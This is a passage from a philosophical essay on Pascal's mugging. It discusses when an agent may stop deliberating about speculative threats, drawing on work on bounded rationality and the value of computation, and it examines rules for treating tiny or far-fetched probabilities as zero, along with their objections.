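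The tenant does have some advantages, however, including feedback. People who buy flats find out what it costs them, and other people hear about it. Steele and Stefánsson caution that agents may miss events they aren't looking for, but an oversight that regularly ruined buyers would come to light sooner or later. Someone who refuses the mugger gets no such feedback, because the victims would die outside our universe and the street would look the same whether they died or not.

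The tenant also knows roughly how landlords and banks behave, which helps in guessing what the calculation has left out and whether it counts for or against renting. For example, the chance that the landlord will sell is a reason against renting. By contrast, the mechanism behind a speculative threat is whatever the storyteller says it is, and changing one word of the story reverses the demand.

Finally, the omitted terms in ordinary decisions seem to be small. If the omitted possibilities have a combined credence of ε, and none of them could change the difference between the two acts by more than M units, then they can't change it by more than ε × M in total. Suppose that buying is ahead by 50 units, the omitted possibilities have a combined credence of 1%, and the worst of them would make a difference of 1,000 units. They can shift the comparison by at most 10 units, so buying is still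 better. With speculative threats, ε might be only one in a billion, but if M is 10¹⁵, the comparison could still shift by a million units. If M has no limit, the omitted possibilities could reverse any computed advantage.

But this last advantage is partly an illusion. M is 1,000 for the tenant only if we don't count the powers that punish flat-buyers. If we do count them, M has no limit for the tenant either, so we can't defend ordinary decisions by saying that what they omit is small unless we have already dismissed the threats. Feedback and known mechanisms support the more limited claim that the tenant's figure is a good estimate of the foreseeable effects of buying, while the mugger's isn't a good estimate of anything.

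If an agent has no information about the unforeseeable effects of its choice, acting on the threats that come to mind amounts to acting at random, so it doesn't help the mugger to reply that those effects make the foreseeable ones trivial. In the ten-scheme example, an agent that follows its partial sum does worse, by about 3.8 units per decision on average, than one that ignores the threats and saves its 10 units. If a mugger chooses the schemes, the agent that follows its partial sum does worse by 10 units every time.

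This defence is fragile, though, because even a slight imbalance between opposite threats could outweigh the 10 units. To check for one, the agent would have to keep thinking about threats, which also uses resources.

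## When is it rational to stop thinking about possible threats?

An agent that spends one second on each punishment scheme can examine 57,600 of them in 16 waking hours. After 80 years of doing nothing else, it will have examined about 1.7 billion, and infinitely many will remain. If "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to examine them all. But the agent could still spend an hour on the list, or every evening for the rest of its life, and the fact that the list is endless doesn't determine how much time it should spend.

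### The price of a thought

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for a standard of good decision-making that suits the information and computing power people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why expected utility theory might need such a standard. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what they already know, so to comply with the theory they would have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that trying would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

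Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe two ways to model a finite agent. One limits how much the agent can compute, and the other sets no limit but reduces its utility as it computes more. A limit alone doesn't help much with threats, because the agent could use its whole capacity on them. Under the second model, the agent has to weigh whether each bit of thinking is worth the lost utility.

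The statistician I. J. Good made this proposal in 1952, when he observed that a less good method may be preferable once the work it saves is counted. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned it into a rule. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents their definition, the value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from doing it and continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best so far. For a single step of thinking, this comes to:

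value of computation = (chance of changing the choice × gain if it changes) − cost

Suppose an agent is about to refuse a stranger's demand. Thinking for another hour would lose the agent 5 units and has a 0.001 chance of changing its mind, which would gain it 1,000 units. The expected gain is 1 unit, so the value of the computation is −4 units and the agent should stop.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, build the same idea into a general model. Their agent chooses a program instead of an action, and the agent's utility depends on what the program does and how much computing it takes. In one example, a person must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and "pass" earns $1. Many people would pass on all but the easiest numbers. The model also explains some apparent biases. Someone who is fairly happy with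 their health plan may sensibly decline to study the alternatives, while a new employee with no plan studies them all.

A threatened agent has no such option. Passing on the prime number earns a dollar whether or not the number is prime, but the mugger threatens to punish the agent for walking away without thinking.

### Higher stakes, more thinking

The agent stopped thinking because the gain was small. If changing its mind would gain 1,000,000 units, the same hour is worth taking:

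| Gain if thinking changes the choice | Expected gain | Value after a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | −4 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | about 10¹² |

With harms of 10¹⁵ units, as in the running example, the hour of thinking would be worthwhile even if its chance of averting the harm were only one in a hundred trillion, since the expected gain would still be 10 units. The possible harm has no upper limit, while a finite agent can't give up more by thinking than everything else it might do with its life. Unbounded stakes therefore cause the same problem when the agent decides what to think about as when it decided whether to pay. Even if it refuses to hand over its wallet, it can still lose one afternoon after another to thinking about the mugger's threats.

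The cost of thinking therefore doesn't justify ignoring threats by itself. It justifies ignoring small ones.

Thinking is also an act, so somebody can imagine a power that punishes it. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, make a related point about people who can't foresee the long-run effects of what they do. Gathering more evidence before they act doesn't avoid the problem, because that also has long-run effects nobody can foresee. If an agent counts every scheme that punishes reflection and every scheme that punishes haste, the expected value of thinking for another minute may be undefined too.

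### Would more thought improve the choice?

The argument for stopping also requires the premise that more thought wouldn't reliably improve the choice. If that is true, the first term in the formula is zero, and multiplying zero by a larger harm still gives zero.

In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent has to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, from a series of signals. Each signal is right more than half the time, but reading it reduces the agent's payoff. Eventually the next signal would add less to the expected payoff than reading it would subtract, so the agent ignores the rest. Suppose that each signal is right 60% of the time, that reading one subtracts 1 unit, and that the agent decides in advance how many to read and then goes with the majority. If a correct guess is worth 1,000 units, the agent should read about 75 signals. If a correct guess is worth 10¹⁵ units, it should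 read fewer than 1,400. Stakes a trillion times higher justify only about 18 times as much reading, because the majority soon becomes almost certain to be right.

So high stakes don't require endless thought when the thought is informative. This helps little if the stakes are 3↑↑↑↑3, because the logarithm of that number is also far too large to write down. If each signal is right exactly half the time, the agent should read none of them, however much depends on the guess. The difficult case is when the signals are only slightly better than chance. If they are right one time in a trillion more often than chance, reading the first one gains 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 units and uses 1.

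Thinking up more threats looks very much like reading worthless signals. An agent that lists imagined powers learns what it is able to imagine, and the stories it has heard are a biased sample anyway. Thorstad and Mogensen give a statistical reason to expect such thinking to do harm. They consider somebody who wants to predict how many miles a car will last. The make and model help. Adding the weight of the driver tends to make the predictions worse, because the formula starts to fit accidents in the data. The expected error of a prediction has three parts:

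expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much the prediction changes when the data change. A more complicated method usually has less bias but more variance, so a crude rule can predict more accurately.

The same formula applies to the ten threats from the previous section, each worth 1,000 units and equally likely to demand an act or forbid it. Let b be the amount by which the full list of threats really favours obeying. An agent that ignores threats is in effect guessing that b is zero, a guess that has no variance but is always wrong by b. An agent that adds up the ten threats gets a total with a standard deviation of about 3,200 units, and a longer list only makes the total noisier. Even if the ten-threat total is right on average, it is a worse estimate than zero unless b is more than about 3,200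 units in either direction.

Thinking longer could even make the answer worse. In *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*, the statistician Diaconis (2003) describes what happened when he thought too hard about tossing a coin. Statisticians already had a good method for predicting the next toss from the proportion of heads so far, often using only about fifty tosses. Diaconis wanted to add some physics, so he tied dental floss to coins to count their turns, and found that a typical toss is fair to two decimal places but not to three. To use this result, he had to state a prior over every possible distribution of speeds and spins. Experts choosing priors in spaces like this have sometimes picked ones that make a reasoner more and more certain of the wrong answer as the data come in. Careful measurement and correct physics had led him from a satisfactory solution to "talking close to nonsense".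 This is only one case, but people who model demons are in a weaker position than Diaconis, because they have nothing like real coins to test.

A well-known principle on the other side, also due to Good, is that free information can never be expected to hurt. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls this Bayesian "lore", according to which every apparent exception involves a hidden cost. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an investor can buy a bond worth 1 unit or a stock that will be worth 3 units with probability ⅔ and −4 with probability ⅓. The stock has an expected value of ⅔, so the investor should choose the bond. An investor who could first find out how the stock will do would buy it only when it was going to be worth 3, and would expect (⅔ × 3) + (⅓ × 1) = 7/3 units. The information is therefore worth 4/3 units. Useless information would be worth zero, not less, because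 the investor could still buy the bond.

I don't think Good's principle saves the mugger's argument. The principle is about an agent that gives every new consideration exactly the weight it deserves. If thinking up more threats is uninformative, that agent gives the results no weight, so it gains nothing from the thinking and loses the time and effort spent on it. An agent that gives the results too much weight does even worse, so both agents should stop thinking up threats.

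But some thinking about threats is ordinary checking, which is informative. If a stranger claims to have put a bomb under the bench, looking under the bench takes a moment and shows whether it is there. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Someone with time to try about a million of the trillion or so combinations has about a one-in-a-million chance, so the attempt is worth about a dollar. If they learn the first 20 digits, they are sure to succeed. A good clue can make a hopeless search worthwhile, and an agent with a clue about a particular threat should use it. Searching through possible demons is still different from searching for the combination, because an agent who thinks of the right demon gets no confirmation comparable to the safe opening.

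Thinking about the rule for handling threats can also be worthwhile. An agent only has to work out once whether its utilities are bounded, or how its credences should fall as a threat grows, and can then apply the answer to every threat it meets.

The remaining case is merely listing threats, where the premise is most plausible. Even there, the mugger can ask how the agent knows that the value of listing them is exactly zero. The list might contain something important, and at these stakes a one-in-a-trillion chance of noticing it would be enough to justify making the list. The agent can reply that a longer list is just as likely to mislead it into a terrible choice. That is probably right, but like the earlier cancellation argument, it works only if the expected benefits and harms of thinking further match exactly, which is implausible.

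The agent might appeal to experience, since there is good evidence that simple rules often do better than elaborate ones. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting the winner of a tennis match by picking the only player whose name you recognise, which works quite well. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this kind of success is local, and that a rule that copes with unforeseen events in everyday life may not cope equally well with consequences on a vast scale. I don't know of a good answer, since an agent that refuses the mugger gets no feedback about his victims.

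### Deciding how long to decide

To use the formula, the agent must estimate the chance that thinking will change its mind, and making that estimate also takes thought. Halpern and Pass admit that their model leaves this out. They assume that the agent already has probabilities for how long a program will run and whether its answer will be right, although calculating them may take a lot of computation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) adds that coming up with the options can also take a lot of work, as it does for a chess player looking for interesting lines of play.

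Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a regress. An agent has to decide whether to pay the mugger. Deliberating takes time and effort, so the agent should also decide how to deliberate. But there are better and worse ways of making that second decision, so it should decide how to decide how to deliberate, and so on. Each step seems as justified as the one before. If the agent can't make any of these decisions until it has made the next one in the series, it never acts.

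People who build planning programs have a practical answer. Finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that some reasoning about what to compute can be better than either none or full optimization. One successful "myopic" method considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation. I. J. Good devised a similar procedure for chess, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes as fairly simple and nearly practical, though far from optimal. These successes show that an agent can end the regress of thinking about what to think about without much computation when its possible gains and losses are limited, as in chess, but not that it can do so when they are unlimited.

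Philosophers have tried to remove the regress in other ways, the most popular of which Thorstad calls the "way of indirection". On this view, an act is rational if it comes from a rational procedure, and the same test applies to procedures at every level. In Barton Lipman's version, the hierarchy of decisions continues to a limit that contains every way of thinking open to the agent, and whatever follows from the best option there counts as rational. In his own version, Philippe Mongin looks for a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same act.

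Thorstad objects that a decision at the limit of an infinite hierarchy doesn't seem to be one that a finite agent ever faces. He also points out that Mongin's solution exists only if the agent's procedure recommends the same act whatever the world is like, and such a procedure is normally irrational because it ignores evidence. A rule of refusing every mugger would stop the regress, but it has the same problem, since the agent would have to keep refusing even after seeing strong evidence of a mugger's powers, such as the sky opening.

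The "way of weakening" lowers the standard instead. Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if it is good enough, and Jon Elster argued that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and act on a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that an agent who stops at an arbitrary level has no guarantee of acting satisfactorily, and that deciding what counts as satisfactory also takes deliberation. Speculative threats make the first problem worse, because an agent who takes them into account has no idea whether refusing to comply is satisfactory.

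Thorstad's own solution is "level separation". The agent faces several separate problems, such as whether to pay and how to deliberate about paying. Each has its own best answer, and the agent doesn't need to solve them all together. It faces only the problems in which it has a real choice, which for people are probably those at the first few levels. Thinking about how to think often requires only noticing a feeling that something is wrong, rather than doing another calculation. If there is a twelfth level, the right thing to do there may be nothing, because deliberating would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting.

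I find this convincing for retirement savings, Thorstad's example, but it helps less with the mugger. Thorstad says that the number of levels doesn't prevent each problem from having a solution, but he allows that a problem may lack one for the usual reasons. Unbounded harm is one such reason. If the expected harm of refusing is undefined, the expected benefit of thinking about refusing may be undefined too, and so may the benefit at the next level. The agent would then escape the regress but still face the original difficulty at whatever level it stopped.

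### When good procedures produce bad choices

If thinking takes time and effort, a sensible way of deciding will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. In Thorstad's example, somebody booking a hotel room for a conference wants one under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first that qualifies. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it makes her reject an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and she ends up in a barely adequate one at nearly $150. If she saw the two rooms together, she would probably change her mind.

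The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox. He wrote in 1921 that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". The other views try to avoid saying this:

| View | Her way of choosing | Her choice of room |
|---|---|---|
| Indirection | Rational | Rational, because a rational procedure produced it |
| Weakening | Rational | Rational, because the room is good enough |
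| Level separation | Rational | Irrational, because a better room was available |

Thorstad's main argument for the last row is that people take back such choices when they see the mistake. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have been right not to check a quick answer to a trivial question, since someone who checked everything would get little done. But nobody who has seen the correct answer insists that 10 cents was rational to believe. A more serious example is a mother who is so busy with her family's immediate needs that she takes a loan she can't repay, and the family is evicted. Her family can still blame her for the loan, even though she used her attention as well as she could.

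Someone who walks past the mugger without a thought can therefore claim both that they were right not to think about the threat and that they were right to refuse. On the indirect view, the first claim establishes the second. On Thorstad's view, a person could have good reason not to think about the threat and still do the wrong thing by refusing.

### The habit and the single case

A habit of ignoring threats is easier to justify than ignoring any particular threat. Under Good's approach, an agent chooses the best way of thinking for the decision in front of it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* raises the problem that, if only that decision counts, it is hard to see how the agent could justify thinking about it in any way but the best one. Over many decisions, however, a crude way of thinking can be the best policy available.

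Suppose that an agent meets 10,000 threats in its life, and the figures from the first example apply to all of them. Thinking about each one would cost 50,000 units altogether. It would change the agent's mind in about 10 cases and gain 1,000 units each time, or 10,000 units in total. The habit of ignoring threats therefore saves 40,000 units. It also leads to about 10 mistakes, and the agent can't tell which they are without doing the thinking that the habit is meant to save. (A habit of refusing may also discourage muggers from trying, which is a separate advantage.)

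However, the average can hide a large loss on a single threat. If thinking about one of the 10,000 threats would gain the agent 1,000,000 units, the habit loses more on that threat than it saves on all the others. And if the agent's threats have no upper limit on their size, the habit's average payoff may be undefined.

Thorstad and Mogensen accept that a decision procedure should depend on the stakes. They think that somebody with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-run consequences. Somebody with $500 should leave the decision to a better-informed organisation if possible, and somebody deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and consider only the near future. These judgements seem right, but they start from intuitions about the cases. Thorstad and Mogensen are replying to the view that distant effects make up most of the expected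 value of nearly every act, and on that view getting out of bed has enormous stakes too. It differs from the billion-dollar decision because nobody can predict or test its distant effects. The same is true of the mugger's demand, although he describes it as if it were like the billion-dollar decision. An agent can reasonably treat his threat like the thousands of other claims it can't investigate, as long as he has offered nothing to set it apart from them.

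The time it takes to think about a threat also can't justify refusing once the agent has done the thinking. In the running example, the calculation takes about a minute, and obeying comes out 990 units better than refusing. An agent can skip the calculation on the grounds that the minute is better spent on something else, but if they do it and still want to refuse, they need a reason to distrust the answer.

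## May very small or far-fetched probabilities be treated as zero?

An agent whose calculation favors paying can object that the result depends entirely on a one-in-a-trillion chance. Small-probability discounting turns this objection into a rule. The agent treats every outcome below some probability threshold as having probability zero, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. With a threshold of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the agent in the running example ignores the stranger's threat, so it expects to lose nothing by refusing and 10 units by paying. The stranger cannot change this by threatening more than 10¹⁵ units of harm.

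The rule leaves the agent's credence unchanged and affects only how the agent uses it. If the sky opened and the stranger appeared at his keyboard, the agent's credence in the threat would rise in the usual way, and the threat would count in full once that credence passed the threshold. Evidence can therefore still persuade the agent, unlike Yudkowsky's Muggle, whose prior was too small for any evidence to overcome.

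### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg gamble, proposed in 1714 to deal with it by treating cases with a very small probability as ones that "must be neglected and counted for nulls", in the translation that Kosonen quotes. The naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because nobody worried about that difference.

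Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in 2019, derives his threshold for ignoring a probability from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg gamble. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the gamble's expected value, so paying $50 means counting the first 50 possibilities and ignoring the rest. This puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton accepts that others may reasonably choose different thresholds.

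Monton holds that agents should discount small probabilities, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 only that they may. If somebody pays the mugger because of a chance below their threshold, they have made a mistake on Monton's view, whereas Smith's view allows that either paying or refusing is rational.

Smith argues that any standard for a practical activity has to tolerate some error. Hayley Clatterbuck's essay for Rethink Priorities, *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, illustrates this with a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm. Clatterbuck worries that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. A builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps by pointing out that the fittings work equally well. Smith needs a similar explanation of why ignoring a one-in-a-trillion chance makes a decision no worse, and his critics deny that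 there is one.

Monton argues that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid an act that will very probably make their life go badly, even if its expected utility is high. He is responding to a traditional defence of expected utility, that over many gambles the average payoff will probably be close to the expected one. At odds of one in a trillion, a lifetime is far too short for the average to get close. Kosonen illustrates this with a dialogue in which Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Heads will bring a thousand googolplex happy planets, and each tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. The chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal, who maximises expected utility, accepts and is ready to go through all 20 million tosses.

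### Where to put the threshold

The agent in the running example has a credence of 10⁻¹², about 2,000 times Monton's threshold, so it would still pay the stranger. Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet, because his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is below the threshold. With a higher threshold, an agent would resist more muggers but could also neglect more serious risks. Under Buffon's, for example, an airline could ignore a fault that destroyed one flight in 20,000.

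Kosonen reports an objection from Beckstead and Thomas that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and only those. If utilities are unbounded, an agent with Monton's threshold still prefers a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a big enough prize to any sure good, which seems hardly more sensible than accepting slightly longer odds. Yet the rule ignores chances just below the threshold, however large the prize. In the devil's chain of swaps, an agent with a threshold of 10⁻⁹ would accept 2,061 swaps and then refuse the next one, because that swap lowers the chance of the prize from just above the threshold to just below it. A vague threshold might make this change less abrupt.

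Clatterbuck adds that the change of principle at the threshold needs explaining, just as physicists can explain why matter behaves differently at very small scales. Suppose an agent can choose between two missile launchers that might stop an asteroid. It prefers a 0.5 chance of success to a 0.49 chance, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, but once both chances are below the threshold, it has no preference.

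### Ten billion threats at once

A danger with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of happening in any given minute. An agent that treats probabilities below 1 in a billion as zero could therefore ignore the danger in every minute, and so ignore it altogether. A driver could likewise justify not wearing a seatbelt on the way to the grocery shop by considering the risk of a crash in each inch of the journey separately.

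One repair is to count outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. All the equally bad crashes then go back together. But speculative threats come in endlessly many sizes, so this repair may leave them divided. Suppose that an agent considers 10¹⁰ mutually exclusive punishment schemes and has a credence of 10⁻¹¹ in each. Each threatens a harm of about 10¹⁵ units, but no two harms are exactly equal. Every scheme is a hundred times less likely than the threshold, so the agent ignores them all. Yet its total credence in them is

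10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹¹ = 0.1

The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these powers exists, and acts as if it were certain that none does.

A version called tail discounting adds up the small chances. The agent ranks each act's possible outcomes from best to worst and treats those at the extreme ends as no better or worse than the nearest outcome it still counts. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, this removes the extra harm threatened by about the worst 100 of the 10¹⁰ schemes. If the schemes all punish refusal, refusing still has an expected harm of about 10¹⁴ units, so the agent should obey.

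This may be the right answer for an agent that thinks all these powers want the same thing. But suppose each power demands a gift of 10 units to a different stranger. Each gift lowers the total chance of punishment by 10⁻¹¹. Since the agent no longer ignores that total, each gift averts about 10,000 units of expected harm and seems well worth making. If the agent judges the threats separately, it ignores a 10% chance of punishment, but if it adds them up, it is again vulnerable to each tiny threat. Tail discounting protects it only if its total credence in such powers is below the threshold.

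### Small risks that accumulate

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities leads people to accept enormous risks for trivial benefits. Suppose a button gives a moment's pleasure and has a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing everybody. An agent that ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁹ will press it whenever it can. After ten billion presses, if the chances are independent, the probability that everybody is dead is about 63%.

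Risks can also accumulate across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The excitement benefits everybody slightly, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. In another, many people each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If everybody treats that chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although it would almost certainly have been stopped if they had all fired.

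The agents could add up the chances for everyone who faces the same choice and treat them as zero only if the total is still negligible. What a person ought to do would then depend on whether strangers on the other side of the world also have asteroid defences, even if nobody can affect what anyone else does. Kosonen considers this a serious drawback, particularly because the chances are independent.

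Adding up the victims' chances of being rewarded doesn't help the mugger much, because those chances aren't independent. Kosonen points out that if a googolplex of people all pay the same mugger, the probability that any of them gets the promised reward is still tiny, since every reward depends on whether he has magic powers. An agent could therefore take the asteroid seriously and still dismiss the mugger. Dismissing many muggers with unrelated stories is harder to defend, because the chances that one of them is telling the truth do add up.

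### Dominance and money pumps

If an agent ignores an outcome entirely, it has no reason to avoid that outcome even when doing so requires no sacrifice. Suppose two equally pleasant streets lead home, and the agent has a credence of 10⁻¹² that a demon will destroy the city if the agent takes the left one. The right street dominates the left because it is at least as good in every case and better in one, but an agent that ignores the demon is indifferent between them.

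Kosonen argues that agents who use the ignored outcomes to break ties still choose dominated options in more complicated cases. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists related problems for an agent that excludes improbable states. The agent won't care whether a small risk becomes much smaller or the harm it threatens becomes much worse, and it won't accept any bet on a state it has excluded. By the same reasoning, it would sell insurance against a billion-dollar loss for a penny if the chance of the loss were one in ten billion, even though the expected payout is ten cents.

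Kosonen thinks the most challenging problem may be money pumps, which are series of choices that lead an agent to a sure loss. They arise because, when one gamble leads to another, the combined probability of an outcome can fall below the threshold even if no probability in either gamble does on its own.

Suppose an agent treats probabilities below a threshold of 10⁻⁹ as zero, and holds a raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning 10 units. It knows that if it wins, somebody will offer to exchange the 10 units for a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁵ units. The agent will accept, because that chance is above the threshold and the exchange has an expected value of 10 million units. Before the draw, however, the chance of winning the raffle and then the larger prize is only 10⁻¹⁰, which the agent treats as zero. It therefore values a ticket that leads to the exchange at nothing, and a ticket without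 the exchange at 0.1 units. As a result, it will pay 0.05 units now to prevent the offer, even though it could decline the offer later for free.

Cibinel (2023) argues that precise rules for ignoring small probabilities, such as tail discounting, lead either to choices as fanatical as those they were meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the problem.

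### Outlandish possibilities

A probability threshold also doesn't distinguish far-fetched offers from merely unlikely ones, a difference most people notice immediately. Kaczmarek describes two offers in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and promises to release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would back away from the man and accept the warlord's offer, even if the two offers had the same expected value.

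He suggests that the two differ because snow in Los Angeles, though unlikely, fits his understanding of how the world works, while the spell would force him to abandon it. He first tries measuring how large a change each possibility would require, which he calls its distance from the actual world. An agent could then ignore any possibility that is far enough away.

This runs into trouble when the agent is unsure how the world works. Kaczmarek imagines three possible events, E1, E2 and E3, and three models of the world that place them at different distances:

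| Model | Credence | Distance of E1 | Distance of E2 | Distance of E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Model 2 | 0.49 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Expected distance | | 102.49 | 98.02 | 102.49 |

If the agent may ignore anything with an expected distance above 100, it may ignore E1 and E3 and treat E2 as certain. But the only model that places E2 close by has a credence of just 2%. (Kaczmarek gives E2's distance as 98.2, which is a small slip.)

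He therefore gives up averaging distances. In his repaired version, a possibility is outlandish if it occurs only in models to which the agent gives very little credence, individually and together. E1 and E3 aren't outlandish, because each fits a model with a credence of 49%. Nor is the snow in Moonshot, since ordinary meteorology allows for it. The spell is outlandish, so the agent may treat Mugger as a certain loss of its change. Starting with a believable mechanism won't help a mugger much, because he will eventually have to claim he can do more good or harm than a normal understanding of the world allows one person to do.

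The repair still requires a threshold, since the agent must decide how little credence in a model counts as very little. Applying the threshold to models instead of events is an improvement, because a long run of coin tosses or a rare kind of weather no longer falls below it. But the ten billion schemes are still a problem. If each scheme belongs to its own model, each is outlandish, even though the claim that one of them is true has a credence of 10% and is not outlandish.

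### Abnormal possibilities

*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith), bases a similar rule on how abnormal a possibility is. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that, given the agent's evidence, its truth would need more explanation than its falsehood. A lottery win is improbable but hardly abnormal, since some ticket had to win. A nuclear war started by a drive to the shops would be very abnormal.

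The agent chooses a limit on abnormality and may ignore every state of the world beyond it. If N is the claim that none of the ignored states obtains, the value of an act is

value(act) = Σ P(state given N) × u(act, state)

where the sum covers the remaining states. An act is permissible if it has the highest value on this formula or the highest ordinary expected utility. The theory therefore permits people to pay the mugger as well as to refuse him.

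Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raise three objections, and Smith answers each. One is that the theory permits dominated acts, as in the example of the two streets. Smith says he could accept this, since an agent that may ignore a state may also treat two acts as equivalent if they differ only in that state. He also offers to break ties by ordinary expected utility, which guarantees that the agent never chooses a dominated act.

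Another objection is that the theory lets people ignore easily treatable illnesses such as Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms in its early stages. Smith replies that abnormality depends on evidence. Someone with no rash, fever or known tick bite may reasonably book a holiday without considering Lyme disease, but may have to consider it after finding a bite.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's remaining objection is that some harms are too severe to ignore, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith answers that a low average level of radon doesn't make a high level in one batch especially hard to explain, so a builder can't use the theory to justify relying on the average. A high level would need explaining if the batch had passed a thorough test. But Smith accepts that the theory permits people to ignore some possible catastrophes, and thinks it should. For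 example, if one route to the grocery shop passes some embassies, taking it slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car and starting a nuclear war. In an expected utility calculation, that chance could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive, but Smith thinks a sensible shopper may ignore it.

This theory works better than a probability threshold when an outcome is divided into smaller ones. A crash in the first inch of a journey needs no more explanation than a crash in any other inch, so dividing the journey into inches doesn't make the risk of a crash disappear. Grouping possibilities together doesn't change whether they can be ignored either, because in Smith's ranking system a group is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member. If each of the ten billion schemes is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the claim that one of them is true.

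The agent then ignores a 10% chance of disaster, which seems too large to ignore. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticised this approach to risk because risks "add up". Smith (2026), in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, argues that a reinterpretation can only partly avoid the criticism. A defender could say that nobody with normal evidence would give the schemes a total credence of 10%. That is probably true of muggers, but it makes the defence depend on probability again.

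Kaczmarek thinks he and Smith would also disagree about Moonshot. Snow at dawn in Los Angeles would need an explanation, so Smith's theory might permit people to turn down the warlord.

### When the evidence is too coarse

Clatterbuck defends discounting without claiming that small chances are unimportant. A player at a fair roulette wheel knows the chance of each number, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a mugger has magic powers. A figure such as 10⁻¹² for the mugger reflects the agent's uncertainty about what the world is like, and the evidence may be too coarse to fix it. Just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide, the agent's evidence may not distinguish a credence of 10⁻¹² from 10⁻¹⁵ or from zero. Clatterbuck argues that the agent may then treat them all as zero.

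This gives a basis for the threshold, which lies roughly where the evidence becomes too weak to distinguish between probabilities. It also explains why the agent stops maximising expected utility there, since it no longer has the information to do so.

But coarse evidence doesn't favour zero over the other values that it fails to rule out. In the running example, the advantage of obeying ranges from −10 units at a credence of zero to +990 units at a credence of 10⁻¹², and rounding down picks the lowest figure. Clatterbuck recognises the problem. If a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, rounding it down to zero looks reckless, because losing a planet is much worse than wasting a missile. She suggests that an agent may act on any credence within the range that its evidence allows, and should choose it partly by how bad it would be to be wrong.

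The mugger can argue that his case is like the missile, since wasting 10 units matters much less than 10¹⁵ units of harm. Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is more reasonable when there are remote dangers on both sides. For example, the missile might have a one in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid and a one in five billion chance of falling into the hands of terrorists who want the asteroid to hit. The agent then has to balance tiny probabilities that it can't estimate, and any error could be disastrous. The mugger's demand is more like this case, because paying him could also provoke some power. Her defence therefore relies on serious threats on both sides, as cancellation does, but it requires only that the agent can't tell which side's threat is greater, not that the two match exactly.

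### Stochastic dominance

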